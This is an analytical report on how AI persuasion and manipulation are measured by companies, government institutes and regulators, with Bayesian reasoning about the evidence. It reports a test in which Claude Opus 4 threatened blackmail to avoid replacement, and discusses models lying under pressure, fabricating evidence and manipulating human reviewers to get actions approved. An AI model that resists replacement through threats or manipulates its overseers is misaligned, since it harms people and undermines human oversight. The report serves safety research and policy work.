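For anyone trying to follow progress, the main loss from OpenAI's decision is a regular measurement. OpenAI used to publish results such as GPT-4o's ranking against human writers on Reddit arguments. Those tests had flaws, but the company ran the same ones on several models. It could have kept publishing the scores even if it stopped promising safeguards for persuasion.

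Documents other than the Preparedness Framework now matter too. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, OpenAI and Anthropic have both published separate frameworks to meet their obligations under a Californian law and European rules. The European code of practice lists harmful manipulation as a risk to assess, so a company that drops persuasion from its own framework may still have to assess it.

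### Anthropic's generational comparison

Anthropic ran one of the few studies comparing how persuasive several generations of one company's models are. In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with a claim, showed them a short argument for it and asked again. The claims covered 28 emerging issues that people were unlikely to have firm views on, such as how to regulate AI companions. Human writers wrote some of the arguments, and Claude models wrote the rest.

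Each generation of Claude was more persuasive than the one before, among both the smaller and the larger models. Arguments by Claude 3 Opus, the newest model at the time, were about as persuasive as those by people, with no statistically significant difference. Claude was most persuasive when allowed to make up evidence.

The design is good for detecting a trend because the claims and procedure stayed the same while the model changed. But each person read only one message, and later trials found that AI's advantage is larger in conversation. The topics were also ones on which people change their opinions easily.

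Unlike Google DeepMind, Anthropic has not made persuasion a trigger for safeguards. In 2025 the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy concerned help with weapons of mass destruction and the automation of AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes tests under that policy and an assessment of whether the models had harmful tendencies of their own.

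One of those tests shows the difference between a tendency and an ability. Claude Opus 4, acting as an assistant at a fictional company, learned from emails that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. In 84% of runs, it threatened to reveal the affair, even when the emails indicated that its replacement shared its values. The engineer didn't exist, so the test couldn't show whether the threat would have worked. Blackmail also takes little insight into a particular person, since almost anyone would see why the threat might work.

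Anthropic has since committed to publishing Risk Reports, which assess the overall risk from its models, and to seeking outside review of the reports under certain conditions. The GovAI reviewer recommends that Google DeepMind do something similar. If Anthropic repeated the persuasion study on each new generation of models, its Risk Reports could include the results.

### xAI's codeword game

xAI, the company behind Grok, assesses harmful manipulation before release but doesn't use human participants. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), it reports results on MakeMeSay, a game that OpenAI devised. Grok has to get another AI model to say a secret codeword without using the word itself. It loses if the other model guesses the codeword or hasn't said it after 15 turns.

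The card also covers several tendencies, which can be compared with the manipulation score. Lower scores are better in every row below except the first, which measures an ability.

| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wins at MakeMeSay | 13% | 8% |
| Lies under pressure | 43% | 27% |
| Adapts its answer to the user's beliefs | 36% | 35% |
| Endorses a user's delusions | 4% | 2% |
| Helps with misuse when its instructions encourage it | 16% | 32% |

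xAI concludes that Grok 4.20 doesn't pose a significant risk from advanced persuasion, since it does badly at a particularly simple manipulation task. That would follow if the game required the same skills as persuading people. But Grok 4.20 was one of the AI persuaders in the expert trials. Its low score in a word game against a small model, a version of Grok 3 Mini, evidently didn't mean that it was bad at changing people's minds.

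The lower score may reflect greater honesty rather than a loss of skill at the game. The attacker has to hide what it is trying to do, and xAI trains its models to be less deceptive, so a more honest model might play worse. xAI measured this ability before adding safeguards, but honesty that comes from training would still be part of the model.

The measure of lying comes from a test called MASK. The tester asks the model about the same fact in a situation where it has a reason to lie and in a neutral setting. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model otherwise consistently states, which is a sensible way to distinguish lies from mistakes. The fall from 43% to 27% shows that Grok lied less often on the test, but MASK doesn't check whether anyone believes the lies, so the result doesn't measure how well Grok can deceive people.

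The last row matters most for misuse. Grok 4.20 follows its operator's instructions more closely than Grok 4 did, and xAI found that this made it more likely to help when those instructions encouraged misuse. Someone building a manipulative chatbot would write instructions like that. However, the test covers misuse in general, and xAI doesn't give a separate rate for manipulation.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and others

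Meta, Microsoft and Amazon each published a framework in February 2025. All three set thresholds for help with weapons and cyberattacks. Microsoft also set one for advanced autonomy, and Amazon set one for automated AI research, but none set a threshold for persuasion or manipulation.

This is a striking omission for Meta, which already runs randomised trials of its advertising models. A framework could use those trials to measure how much more effective each new model is at changing what people buy. Microsoft and Amazon also sell advertising and could do the same.

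Some developers publish very little about dangerous abilities of any kind. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared the tests that seven companies had reported for their main models by July 2025. It found more than ten evaluations of chemical and biological risks for Claude 4 Opus and none for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Companies that haven't reported tests for weapons are unlikely to have run costly trials of manipulation. Anyone can download and modify R1, so DeepSeek can't monitor how most people use it.

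### Misuse found after release

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports on people who used their models for propaganda, fraud or hacking. The reports cover actual attempts to influence the public, which laboratory trials cannot. Investigators can usually see what someone asked the model to write, but they can rarely tell whether it changed anyone's mind.

In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 fake political accounts on social media for several clients. Claude wrote posts and also decided when each account should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their content went viral. The case is good evidence that people were trying to automate influence, but weak evidence about whether they succeeded, since an account can collect replies without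 persuading anybody.

The number of cases in these reports is a poor measure of trends. It rises when a company hires more investigators or gains more users, and falls when propagandists move to models they can run on their own computers. A better measure would be the reach of each operation, scored the same way every year. On the six-point scale in OpenAI's first report on influence operations, several cases scored 4 or 5 would be a clear warning, even if the total stayed the same.

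Misuse reports can also affect what a company does before release. When Google DeepMind decides whether its safeguards are adequate, it considers how often people have tried to misuse models with similar abilities and how serious the results were. This works reasonably well for harms that leave obvious traces, but successful manipulation often leaves none because the victims may never realise it happened. A company that knows of no incidents could then conclude that weak safeguards were enough.

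### Predicting people's choices

None of the frameworks and model reports described above uses a model's ability to predict human choices as a measure of safety. Developers test whether models can write malware or help with laboratory work, but tests of how well models predict human behaviour, such as Centaur and BehaviorBench, come from researchers who want to understand or simulate it.

At present, it would be hard to justify mandatory safeguards for models that pass a set threshold in predicting people's choices. Predicting a choice does no harm by itself, and nobody has shown how accurate a model would have to be to become dangerous. Better prediction also has many benign uses.

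A company that runs manipulation trials already has nearly everything it needs to measure prediction, even without setting a threshold. Before each conversation, it could have the model use the participant's first rating and basic details to predict how that person would respond to two different arguments. It could then randomly choose which argument the person heard. The results would show whether the model predicted individual reactions better than a simple average did, and whether the people it predicted would be persuadable were. In a trial the size of the nine Gemini studies, with about 10,000 participants, this would add almost nothing to the cost. Repeating the test for every generation of models would also show whether they were becoming more persuasive because they were better at predicting how people would react.

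## What government institutes, regulators and independent evaluators track

AI companies choose which tests to run and which results to publish. Outside testers have less to gain from a flattering score, and they can give rival companies' models the same test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has run some of the largest trials of AI influence. In the European Union, companies that sign a code of practice commit to assessing manipulation themselves.

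### AISI's persuasion results

AISI has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023 and summarised the results in its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report plots models' hacking and biology scores against their release dates, but does not do this for persuasion. Models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in early 2024 and 50% by late 2025. On biology questions, they scored about 40% below experts with PhDs in 2022 and about 60% above them in 2025.

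For persuasion, AISI plots the size of each model's effect on people's opinions against the computing power used to train it, using data from the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues. The plot helps predict how persuasive a larger model might be, but it doesn't show how much more persuasive AI has become since last year.

Converting the plot into a yearly trend requires an assumption about how fast computing power grows:

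points per year = points per tenfold increase × log₁₀(yearly growth)

If the computing power behind leading models grew fourfold each year (an invented figure), persuasion would rise by 1.59 × log₁₀(4) ≈ 0.96 points a year at the trials' rate of 1.59 points per tenfold increase. But AISI expects future gains to come more from post-training than from size, and its plot leaves out post-training.

AISI can run most of its hacking tests automatically, and it usually repeats each task ten times per model. A persuasion trial needs new participants every time, which probably explains why AISI has no comparable series of persuasion results.

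AISI said it aimed to publish the Trends Report regularly, but it had not listed a second edition by 25 November 2026. During 2026 it published separate hacking results for several new models, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3. Its blog posts on human influence that year covered whether models admit to being AI and how a question's wording affects a model's tendency to agree with the user. Neither measured the effect on people. AISI also supported the 2026 trials on expert persuaders and petitions, but these covered different issues and measured different outcomes from the earlier trials, so the results can't be combined to show a trend.

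In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about AISI's trials with almost 100,000 people, Gausen reports that AI is "superhuman" at extracting secrets. The evidence comes from 16,000 people who played deception games and had an incentive to withhold information from a partner if that partner was AI. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* describes a game of this kind, in which a detective chats with a player who may be lying and tries to work out that player's gender.

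Extracting a secret seems to depend more on modelling people than winning a political argument does, because the detective has to infer what the other person is hiding. But people may have revealed their secrets just because they mistook the AI for a human, in which case the game mostly measures how well the AI impersonates one. Gausen gives no scores for individual models, so we can't tell from the talk whether newer ones are better at the game.

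According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), these findings will inform policy and the government's work with AI companies. They do not automatically trigger any government decision, and the government does not name a level of persuasiveness at which it would act.

### Emotional dependence

AISI also studies people who use AI for company or emotional support. In its survey of 2,028 British adults, 33% had used AI this way in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most of the 33% used general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and a small minority used apps designed for companionship.

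These figures may be too high. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same figures from the same number of people, who were about to start a month-long experiment with AI. The researchers matched the sample to the census, but people who agree to talk to an AI every weekday for a month are probably keener on AI than most people.

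The survey is still useful because it measures exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that digital content usually varies far more in how many people see it than in how persuasive it is to each of them. They also note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective, whereas the persuaders in their trials were strangers. If people come to treat an AI as a friend, it might gain some of that advantage.

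Kirk and colleagues tested what makes people attached to an AI. They changed how warm and sociable Llama 3.1 70B was with a steering vector, a fixed adjustment to the numbers inside a model as it processes text:

adjusted activity = original activity + λ × steering vector

At λ = 1 the model was very friendly and talked about itself, at λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at λ = 0 it behaved as usual. The 2,028 people each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

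In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But over the month people became sadder when conversations ended, and slightly more so with the friendly versions. Much of the increase came in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access. Their mental and social wellbeing showed no detectable improvement.

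Friendliness raised people's reliance on the AI, which included acting on its advice, by only 2.7 points, while discussing personal matters instead of politics raised it by 8.6. Some of the larger effect was nearly guaranteed, because the reliance measure also counted wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions. A more direct test would have the AI argue for a policy after a month of conversations and compare its persuasiveness with that of an AI the person had just met.

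In the same study, Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on how strongly their behavior was aimed at building a relationship with the user. On a scale from 1 to 10, the average rose by 0.95 points a year. The ratings describe what models do, so they resemble a propensity score more than a measure of influence. Attachment was strongest with moderately friendly versions of Llama, so if models keep getting friendlier, people could eventually become less attached to them.

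AISI has looked for signs of dependence outside experiments too. During one outage of the companion service Character.AI, posts on a Reddit forum about the service rose to more than 30 times the usual rate of about 33 an hour. Many people who posted during outages described anxiety, restlessness or lost sleep. However, users of any popular service complain when it stops working, and those who post are probably the most upset.

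### What the European code requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most advanced ones. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the rules have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Companies can demonstrate compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which includes a safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

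CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies following this chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each one, they gather existing evidence, test the model, work out how harm could occur, and estimate how likely and severe it would be. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

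The law firm BCLP notes that signatories must send a report on all this to the Commission's AI Office before they put a model on the market. They must also report serious incidents, with a deadline of two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These deadlines suit events that people notice straight away, but a campaign that gradually changed voters' opinions might never produce an obvious incident.

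The public sees less than the AI Office does, because companies only have to publish summaries of their reports, and only where necessary. Companies can choose to publish much more, as Google DeepMind did in its long report on Gemini 4 Argon.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation (Kroet, 2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list either. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the AI Act and show their compliance in some other way.

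Because OpenAI signed, it still has to assess manipulation, but the code leaves companies a lot of freedom in how they do this. Google DeepMind and xAI signed the same chapter. Their results can't be compared, because Google DeepMind runs trials with people, while xAI's published manipulation test is a word game against another AI.

The AI Office is also paying for its own tests. The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender* describes a €9.08 million contract in six parts, one of which covers harmful manipulation. The contractors will run workshops, develop tests and monitor risks. According to the European Commission's *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the workshops will also produce thresholds, and the Commission will keep the new tests private. Secrecy will make it harder for developers to train their models to pass, but nobody outside the Commission will see any trend unless it publishes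 the scores.

Data from ordinary use could add to these tests. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the AI Office met signatories in July 2026 to discuss how such data could support risk assessments after release.

### METR's model framework

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, has written an example safety framework that a company might adopt to follow the code. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. Those people could include the staff who decide whether an AI system is safe, which was Kumar and Garrabrant's concern.

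The framework turns the code into a sequence of steps:

1. During development, run quick tests at set points, such as each doubling of effective computing power (which also counts better algorithms), the end of each phase of post-training, and before giving the model new tools.
2. For each risk, define at least one level of ability beyond that of current models, and the safeguards it would require.
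3. Before release, run a full assessment and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable.
4. Repeat the full assessment at least every six months for the most capable model on the market, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed or a better model is less than a month away.

Testing after each phase of post-training could catch a jump in persuasiveness like the one between two versions of GPT-4o. But METR allows these quick tests to be automated, and Gausen argues that automated tests can't show how a model affects people. A human trial would fit better in the six-monthly assessment. If a company used the same trial each time, it would have five results after two years, enough to start looking for a trend.

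Choosing the level for manipulation is difficult. For cyberattacks, METR suggests the point at which a model succeeds half the time on problems that take a typical human expert eight hours. Two companies could apply that standard and get comparable answers. An equivalent for persuasion would have to specify the issue, the length of the conversation and the comparison group. METR stresses that the code doesn't prescribe the levels it suggests, so companies can choose others.

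### American and international testing

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) worked with AISI in 2026 to test the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. SecureBio (2026) says CAISI has also commissioned tests of biological risk from it. Neither project would detect a change in a model's ability to influence people.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews research by others, so it can't include regular measurements that nobody has taken. According to Inside Privacy, it notes that manipulation can be difficult to detect in practice, which makes evidence hard to gather.

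Government institutes could agree on a shared persuasion trial through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice for testing. If several members ran the same trial on the same models, they could find out whether results from one country apply in others.

### Who tracks each signal

The table lists who measures each signal in Britain, the EU and the US. "None" in the last column means no known safety decision depends on the result.

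| Signal | Who measures it | How often | Are results public? | Safety decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of unseen choices | Academic researchers | No schedule | Yes | None |
| Simulation of groups | Academic researchers | No schedule | Yes | None |
| Persuasive effect | AISI, academic researchers, Google DeepMind | No schedule at AISI; some new models at Google DeepMind | Mostly, but not Google DeepMind's alert threshold | Google DeepMind's safeguards; release under the EU code |
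| Personalisation effect | AISI, academic researchers | No schedule | Yes | None |
| Success at deceiving people | AISI; Google DeepMind, as part of manipulation | No schedule at AISI; some new models at Google DeepMind | Partly | May inform the same decisions as persuasive effect |
| Scam conversion | Academic researchers, with harmless emails | No schedule | Yes | None |
| Advertising lift | Advertising platforms and advertisers | Unknown | Rarely | None |

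The lack of a yearly persuasion trial is hard to justify by cost. At Beth Barnes's figure of $20 an hour, paying 2,000 people for 20 minutes each would cost about $13,000, before staff costs. If half talked to the AI and half were in a control group, a change of about 2.5 points between years would be statistically significant. Cost is a more plausible reason for not running a yearly trial of personalisation, because detecting a gain as small as the 0.43 points in the 2025 trials would take about 68,000 people, or roughly $450,000 at the same rate.

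The obstacle to measuring how well scams work is mainly ethical, since no institute can try to take people's savings to see how many pay. AISI has instead developed a way to measure how much AI models can help with three fraud and cybercrime scenarios. This measures the help a criminal could get from a model, but not how many victims would fall for the resulting scam. The FBI and British banks publish the amount of money lost, but not the share of targets who fall for a scam.

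For advertising lift, the obstacle is commercial secrecy, and no regulator appears to require the platforms to publish a regular figure.

Tests of prediction and simulation take few resources to run once researchers have collected the human data, and the results are already public. There is no agreed threshold, but an institute could publish a score every year without one. After a few years, it would have a trend to compare with the persuasion results and a better basis for choosing a threshold.

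## How far each observation should move a planner

A planner can combine signals by multiplying their likelihood ratios, but only if each signal adds information that the others lack. Many signals of AI's influence overlap, because general progress in AI raises several of them at once. The calculation below ignores this overlap at first and then corrects for it. The observations are real, but the probabilities are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

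### A first calculation

Suppose a planner starts by giving the tractability hypothesis a 25% chance, which is odds of 1 to 3.

| Observation | Probability if tractable | Probability if near the limit | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger models predict choices in unfamiliar experiments better | 80% | 40% | 2.0 |
| AI out-persuades champion debaters and canvassers | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| After a week of texting, people trust an AI more than a trained human | 60% | 40% | 1.5 |
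| Meta reports 15.7% more advert conversions on Facebook | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| A year of progress barely improves predictions of individuals' answers | 35% | 70% | 0.5 |

The first observation gets the highest ratio because it concerns prediction in new situations, where the two hypotheses' predictions differ most. Clark (2026) calls the persuasion results "definitive" in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 462*. That is fair if it refers to who wins a typed conversation. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that coached debaters tied with an AI limited to human speed and length, so the win is weaker evidence that AI understands people. The texting experiment had only 22 participants, and richer data could explain Meta's gain. The last observation comes from BehaviorBench, which has no noise ceiling for individuals, so a ratio far below 0.5 would be hard to justify.

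Multiplying the five ratios gives

2.0 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.5 = 2.7

The odds rise from 1/3 to 0.9, a probability of 47%. The 26% rise in fraud losses reported by the FBI would not change this, because it is about equally likely under either hypothesis.

### Counting the same progress more than once

The four favourable observations probably share a cause. A more capable general model should predict experiments better, produce more arguments and hold a more natural conversation, whichever hypothesis is true. Meta's advertising models presumably benefit from some of the same advances.

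AI test scores tend to rise together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single general factor accounted for 75% of the variation in scores. Hu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between skill at simulating people and scores on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test.

*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which combines many indicators of consciousness in AI, compares weighing them to checking a story in newspapers. A second copy of the same newspaper doesn't help confirm the story. A different newspaper that relied on the same news agency helps a little, but less than one with its own reporter.

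Even a small correlation between observations can considerably weaken their combined evidence. In an example from *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), a set of observations favours one explanation by 20.67 to 1 if they are independent. The ratio falls to 13.78 if the correlation between them is 0.02, and to 2.21 if it is 0.30.

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, give a formula for the number of independent observations that a group of correlated ones is worth:

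effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of observations and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.1, even a thousand observations give less information than ten independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that such limits "tend to be remarkably low".

For a rough value of ρ, the planner could use Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, which reports a median correlation of 0.68 between AI benchmarks in different categories. The four favourable observations are then worth 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.68) = 1.32 independent ones. One way to apply this is to count the strongest in full and let the other three share the remaining 0.32, or about 0.105 each. Counting a tenth of an observation means raising its likelihood ratio to the power of a tenth:

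2.0 × (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.2)^0.105 = 2.2

The fifth observation keeps its full ratio of 0.5. General progress should have improved predictions of individuals, so it can't explain why they barely changed. The combined ratio is therefore 2.2 × 0.5 = 1.1, which raises the planner's probability from 25% to 27% instead of 47%.

This correction may be too severe. Epoch AI warns that comparing models released years apart inflates its correlations, because a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test. The planner needs to know how closely the signals would move together if one of the hypotheses were known to be true, and nobody has measured that. If ρ were 0.3, the answer would be 32%. A more careful planner could build a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link, and include general progress as a cause of several signals. *Toward Risk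 Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes such networks for combining indicators of cyber risk.

### Why striking results are weaker than they look

The evidence is also weaker because people hear about the most striking results. Suppose a large persuasive gain would appear in 40% of trials if human choice is tractable and 5% if it isn't. If one trial chosen in advance finds such a gain, the likelihood ratio is 8. Now suppose 20 teams run trials and newspapers report only the most impressive one. The chance that at least one team finds a large gain is almost 100% if choice is tractable and still 64% (1 − 0.95^20) if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 1.6.

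Kamitani and Shirakawa attribute this mistake to misdescribing the observation. The planner has learned that at least one of 20 trials succeeded, which is much less surprising than a particular trial succeeding. Preregistration doesn't solve this, because it can't stop journalists from picking the best study or companies from announcing only their best quarter.

An indicator also becomes less informative as it ages and once developers train for it. If every company trains its models on published persuasion trials, high scores become likely under both hypotheses and the likelihood ratio approaches 1. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) cites a finding that nearly half of 60 benchmarks are saturated, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum to be distinguished, and that older benchmarks are more often saturated. Testers can slow both effects by keeping some questions private and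 replacing them regularly.

### A list to write in advance

The best protection against both problems is to decide beforehand which tests will count, how large a result must be, and what would be evidence against the hypothesis. The list below applies to results published by the end of 2028, and its likelihood ratios are again illustrations.

| Measurement | Would raise confidence | Would lower confidence |
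|---|---|---|
| Share of what is predictable that the best model captures in new, unfamiliar experiments | Up by 30 points or more (ratio 5) | Up by less than 5 points, with at least 30 still to gain (0.4) |
| Extra persuasion from a correct profile of the listener, with the number of claims held equal | 3 points or more (6) | Less than 1 point (0.5) |
| AI's lead over coached debaters at human speed and length | 4 points or more (2.5) | No lead (0.5) |
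| Extra purchases caused by a new advertising model, compared with an old one given the same data and budget | At least 50% more (3) | Less than 5% more (0.5) |
| Clicks on harmless phishing emails personalised by AI, compared with those personalised by people | At least 1.5 times as many (2) | Still fewer (0.5) |

The probabilities behind each row have to be consistent, so a planner who would become more confident after a success must also become less confident after a failure. In the first row, if human choice is tractable, the planner might give the large rise a 40% chance and the small rise 20%, which leaves 40% for results in between. If it isn't tractable, those chances might be 8%, 50% and 42%. Results in between are about equally likely either way, so they should barely change the planner's view.

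A failure counts as evidence only if the test could have detected a success. Detecting a 1-point gain from personalisation would take about 6,300 people per group, so a trial with 200 people that finds nothing isn't evidence either way. The planner also needs to correct for overlap between rows again, because general progress in AI could improve results in several of them at once.

### Tying a result to a response

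A changed probability is useful only if it changes what someone does. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises that tie a particular ability, called a tripwire, to particular safeguards. Once a model has the ability, the developer must have the safeguards in place or delay the model until they are ready. Because tests are imperfect, a developer can act as soon as a model comes close to the tripwire.

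*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) makes the link more precise by drawing on industries such as nuclear power. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the situation is, and a key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. Once a developer decides how much risk to tolerate, each level of the risk indicator implies a minimum level of the control indicator. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a hacking benchmark requires a certain standard of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%.

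An equivalent rule for human modelling might start with the second row of the list. If a correct profile of the listener adds 3 points to a model's persuasive effect, reviewers must still reject at least 95% of planted harmful actions when the model argues for them. If they can't, the company stops relying on their approval for high-stakes actions. (The 95% is invented, and a real figure would depend on how much damage one wrong approval could do.)

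*Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reviews complaints that companies' existing commitments define capability levels too loosely to trigger any action reliably. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum threshold and a shared way of measuring it, so that outsiders can check whether a model has crossed it. The proposal covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, but not manipulation.

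*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) objects that capability thresholds often neglect conditions outside the company. Campos and colleagues partly address this by also recommending external risk indicators, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models. For manipulation, one such indicator could be the share of bank customers who pay despite a scam warning.

The rules are hard to follow even for a company that takes them seriously. Anthropic (2026) found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous" than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests on biological weapons, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. It also couldn't show that the risk was high, partly because longer studies finished only after more powerful models had arrived. Persuasion trials with follow-ups months later will have the same timing problem.

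Holden Karnofsky helped develop if-then commitments and led the revision of Anthropic's policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that a model hadn't crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had could have forced Anthropic to pause unilaterally. In February 2026 the company dropped the implied promise to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, worry that this makes the release of dangerous models more likely, but on balance they prefer it to a promise the company wouldn't keep. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that models have already met, or nearly met, conditions that people in 2020 would have set for a pause, such as appearing deceptive.

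The Carnegie paper concedes that if-then rules may fit poorly where damage builds up over many small incidents, as it does with most fraud and propaganda. They seem better suited to a company's own approval process, where one successful manipulation could have serious consequences and the company controls the safeguards.

### Plans that depend on the answer

Human approval of AI actions is the plan that would be weakened most if the tractability hypothesis were true, because systems might be able to predict what their reviewers will approve, as Kumar and Garrabrant worry. Training on human ratings has the same weakness earlier in development, because a model that predicts raters well can learn to produce answers they like instead of correct ones.

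Security that depends on staff refusing to share passwords or bypass procedures works only if they can resist a persuader who may know a lot about them. Plans that rely on public debate to correct mistakes are also vulnerable to persuasion. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that persuasive technology could damage collective reasoning even if developers solved alignment in the narrow sense that each system does what its operator wants.

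Other safeguards work whichever hypothesis is true. A computer-checked proof is valid or invalid no matter how appealing its explanation is. Limits on what an AI system can access and payment delays that no employee can waive don't depend on anyone judging the system's arguments. But people still decide what to prove and what the limits should be, so an AI system could try to persuade them to choose badly.

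A planner can test a particular plan without first settling the general hypothesis. A company can plant harmful requests among ordinary ones, have its best model argue for them, and count how many of the harmful ones its reviewers approve. If they approve a third, the company has a problem even if AI remains poor at predicting votes or purchases.

### False alarms and late action

Whether to act depends on costs as well as probabilities. In the simplest case, where a safeguard helps only if the tractability hypothesis is true, it is worth buying when

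probability > cost of the safeguard / loss it would prevent

Suppose an automated second check on AI actions costs $2 million and would prevent $10 million in expected losses if human choice is tractable. The check is worth buying if the probability that human choice is tractable is above 20%. Redesigning the whole process so that nothing important rests on human approval costs another $4 million and would prevent a further $10 million, so it is worth buying if the probability is above 40%. A planner who multiplied all five ratios and got 47% would buy both. Correcting for overlap lowers the probability to 27%, which justifies only the automated check.

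Adding a second check that turns out to be unnecessary wastes some money and slows people down. If planners add it too late, reviewers may already have approved something irreversible. This favours starting early on safeguards that are cheap or take a long time to build, even when the probability of needing them is modest.

Other false alarms do more harm. Stopping chatbots from discussing politics would take away a source of information that, in AISI's British experiment, taught people about as much as searching the web. Karnofsky also worries that a company that pauses on weak evidence will look alarmist, which could make later warnings less persuasive. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how many false alarms and missed warnings are tolerable, then adjusting thresholds on a regular schedule and after major changes to a system. A company that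 relies on human approval would have reason to repeat the test with planted requests for every major new model.
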